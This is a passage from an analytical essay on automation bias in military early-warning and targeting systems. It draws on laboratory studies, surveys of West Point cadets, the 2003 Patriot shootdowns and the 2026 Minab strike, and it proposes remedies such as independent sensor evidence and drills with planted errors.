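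| Filter, and a crew that relies on it | 41 |
| Filter that hides the tracks it rejects | 100 |

The table assumes that crews notice every launch the filter passes, and that the launches it rejects are no harder for people to spot than others. A crew that relies on the filter still does much better than a crew without one, but it misses nearly 14 times as many launches as engineers would expect if they assumed that people stayed just as alert. If the filter missed more than about 7 percent of launches, a crew that relied on it would do worse than a crew with no filter. If the filter also hid the tracks it rejected, that threshold would fall to 3 percent.

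A second experiment, with 144 students, tested possible remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, perhaps because both people looked at the same screen and the second also had arithmetic to do. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor telling students they must verify helped. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

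The students had practiced for ten minutes and had little at stake, so their error rates are weak evidence about trained crews. But experienced people make these errors too. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline-style automation on pilots who flew with it. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. An officer on a warning conference could make the same mistake and honestly report a confirmation that did not exist.

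### When people hear that a system is well tested

Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study is much larger but measures something narrower. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they called the adviser extensively tested or still in testing.

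People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. They had an estimated 25 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they do not show how much of the reliance was a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had some university education. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the others. The researchers suggest that military training and greater familiarity with AI could explain the difference.

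That may be right, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the comparison group got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but this can't fully correct for a task that many people may not have understood.

The claim about testing influenced the cadets more than the comparison group. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they said it was still in testing. For the comparison group, the two figures were almost the same. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it usually would be outside a laboratory. But in this experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, and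 the cadets had no way to check the claim. A warning officer who hears that engineers have verified a filter is in the same position, because a faulty filter that passes its checks is also called verified.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

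Skitka's students followed about 65 percent of wrong instructions, compared with the cadets' 8 percent. The order of events may explain much of this gap. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they got any advice, whereas the students saw the aid's instruction while they were busy with something else and had to look elsewhere on the screen to check it. A warning crew whose software has already labeled each track is more like the students. The aircraft experiments did not test omission errors, so they provide no evidence about what crews would do with tracks that a filter had hidden.

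Research on nuclear threats is less relevant to warning crews than its subject suggests. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine Russian nuclear threats during an invasion of Estonia. Threats that a machine would carry out seemed somewhat more credible or effective than threats that depended on a person, although results varied between samples. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. The study measured opinions about an enemy's launch system, and nobody in it had to judge a warning.

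### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Real cases involve trained operators, though each case has several causes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units involved normally defaulted to the automated settings.

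The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

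The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area and very little evidence apart from the software's classification. The Army had trained them to recognize generic threats but had not concentrated on identifying false alarms.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically in the war and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved about 41,000 allied flights and only nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles, so almost everything in the air was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

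The Patriot case is closer to nuclear warning than the laboratory studies are, because trained operators received a confident classification from a machine and had never practiced questioning one. However, a strategic warning center has more people, sensors and time than a Patriot battery, and its officers do not fire at what they detect.

### What reporting has established about Minab

Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, in the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. The findings were still unpublished in October, so accounts of AI's role depend on what officials have told reporters.

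The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images had shown the changes for years, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed these changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a similar report from the Los Angeles Times that investigators found an analyst's note had been missed and computer systems did not share data.

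Bloomberg also reported that Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. The officials Bloomberg interviewed listed heavy reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and too little time among the causes. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

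These accounts are compatible. An old record could have misled a planner who used no AI, so Minab is weak evidence that a model made its own error. No reporting has established that reviewers trusted the software more than they should have. The clearer lesson is that checking Maven's recommendation against the same outdated database would not have exposed the error. Semafor notes that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

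Speed made a careful comparison harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners may have reviewed many of those targets well in advance, but former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people using it may not have been able to keep up.

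Another incident from the same war came closer to a nuclear false alarm. That spring, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. Someone had used AI in producing the report, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military began planning a response. A report like this could also make a warning officer more likely to believe a false alarm.

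### When the machine is right

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members under stress reported that it was diving toward the ship. If the crew had believed the altitude readings, they would have had a strong reason to hold fire.

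On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. An officer on the carrier group's staff then noticed that the display marked the supposed missile as friendly, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who had to give the cease-fire order, did not do so for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

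Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warn that badly designed automation could leave users unable to understand it and ready to defer to it over their own judgment. Skitka's results support both points, since the aid improved performance on ordinary events but worsened it when the aid failed.

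This is a good argument for keeping automation in warning centers, but a weaker one for letting it overrule people. Software works best on common events that its designers understood. The most dangerous warnings are likely to be unusual, and an officer may have information about them that the software lacks.

### What a person in the loop needs

Governments that promise human control mostly promise that a person will be present at the decision. People were present in all the cases above, but a person can correct a machine only under certain conditions, and the Patriot crew lacked several of them.

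Operators most need evidence that does not come from the machine. In June 1980, officers could compare the false numbers with sensor data that had bypassed NORAD's computers, and Petrov could at least wait to see whether radar detected anything. Without such evidence, an officer who doubts the screen can only guess. Adding reviewers does not help if they all consult the same database.

Officers also need enough time to use the evidence, and how much they need depends on how long the next independent observation takes to arrive. If radar cannot confirm a launch for five minutes, an officer who must decide in three has a formal right to disagree but no evidence on which to base a disagreement.

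Authority is harder to assess because it depends on what happens to people who use it. An officer who passes on a false alarm has followed procedure, but one who stops a real alarm may have caused a catastrophe. Passing the warning on is therefore safer for the officer, even when it isn't safer for the country. With an all-clear, the incentives favor doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an officer who never questions an all-clear risks little blame. Commanders can change these incentives by stating in advance which doubts justify a delay, and by not punishing officers who raise such doubts and turn out to be wrong.

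Practice matters because crews rarely need to disagree with a machine, and a very good filter gives them almost no experience of its failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a filter may therefore make its remaining errors harder for the crew to catch.

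### Which remedies would help

Designers often propose displaying the software's uncertainty. A percentage alone would not help much, because a model can assign high confidence to an object that its training did not include. A more useful display would list which sensors had detected the object, which had scanned the area without detecting it, and which could not have detected it yet. Officers could then tell missing evidence from evidence against an attack. But the display should be simple. Kahn and colleagues warn that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

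Giving crews the raw sensor data is necessary but not enough. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the aid. Officers would be more likely to use the data if, like the cadets, they had to record their own judgment before the software displayed its answer. Crews could not do this for thousands of tracks a month, but they could for the few that might lead to a threat conference. The same principle applies to targeting. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after Minab. That would add protection if the AI compared current satellite images with the old record, but very little if it only searched the old record faster.

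Drills with planted errors would give crews the practice they lack. They should include false alarms that the software accepts and launches that it rejects. The launches are more important, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors. If a crew faced one planted launch a week among the rejected tracks and found all 52 in a year, its miss rate for launches of that kind would be below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Finding one every week would also give the crew a reason to keep looking.

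Crews would behave most naturally in drills if errors appeared on live screens without notice, but that would risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979, and a crew used to surprise drills might mistake a real attack for one. A separate site with recorded sensor data is much safer. Officers there would know they were not on live duty, but instructors could still leave them to work out which shifts contained errors.

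A posture that allows more time would help most with false alarms, because some evidence takes time to arrive. Crews had to track Soviet missiles in March 1980 and a Norwegian rocket in January 1995 for several minutes before they could rule out an attack. No display or drill could have provided that information at launch. But a government can risk waiting only if it expects enough of its forces to survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that governments without that confidence are also the most likely to accept risky automation. Submarines and mobile launchers that are hard for an enemy to find would therefore reduce both the pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning and the temptation to automate its assessment.
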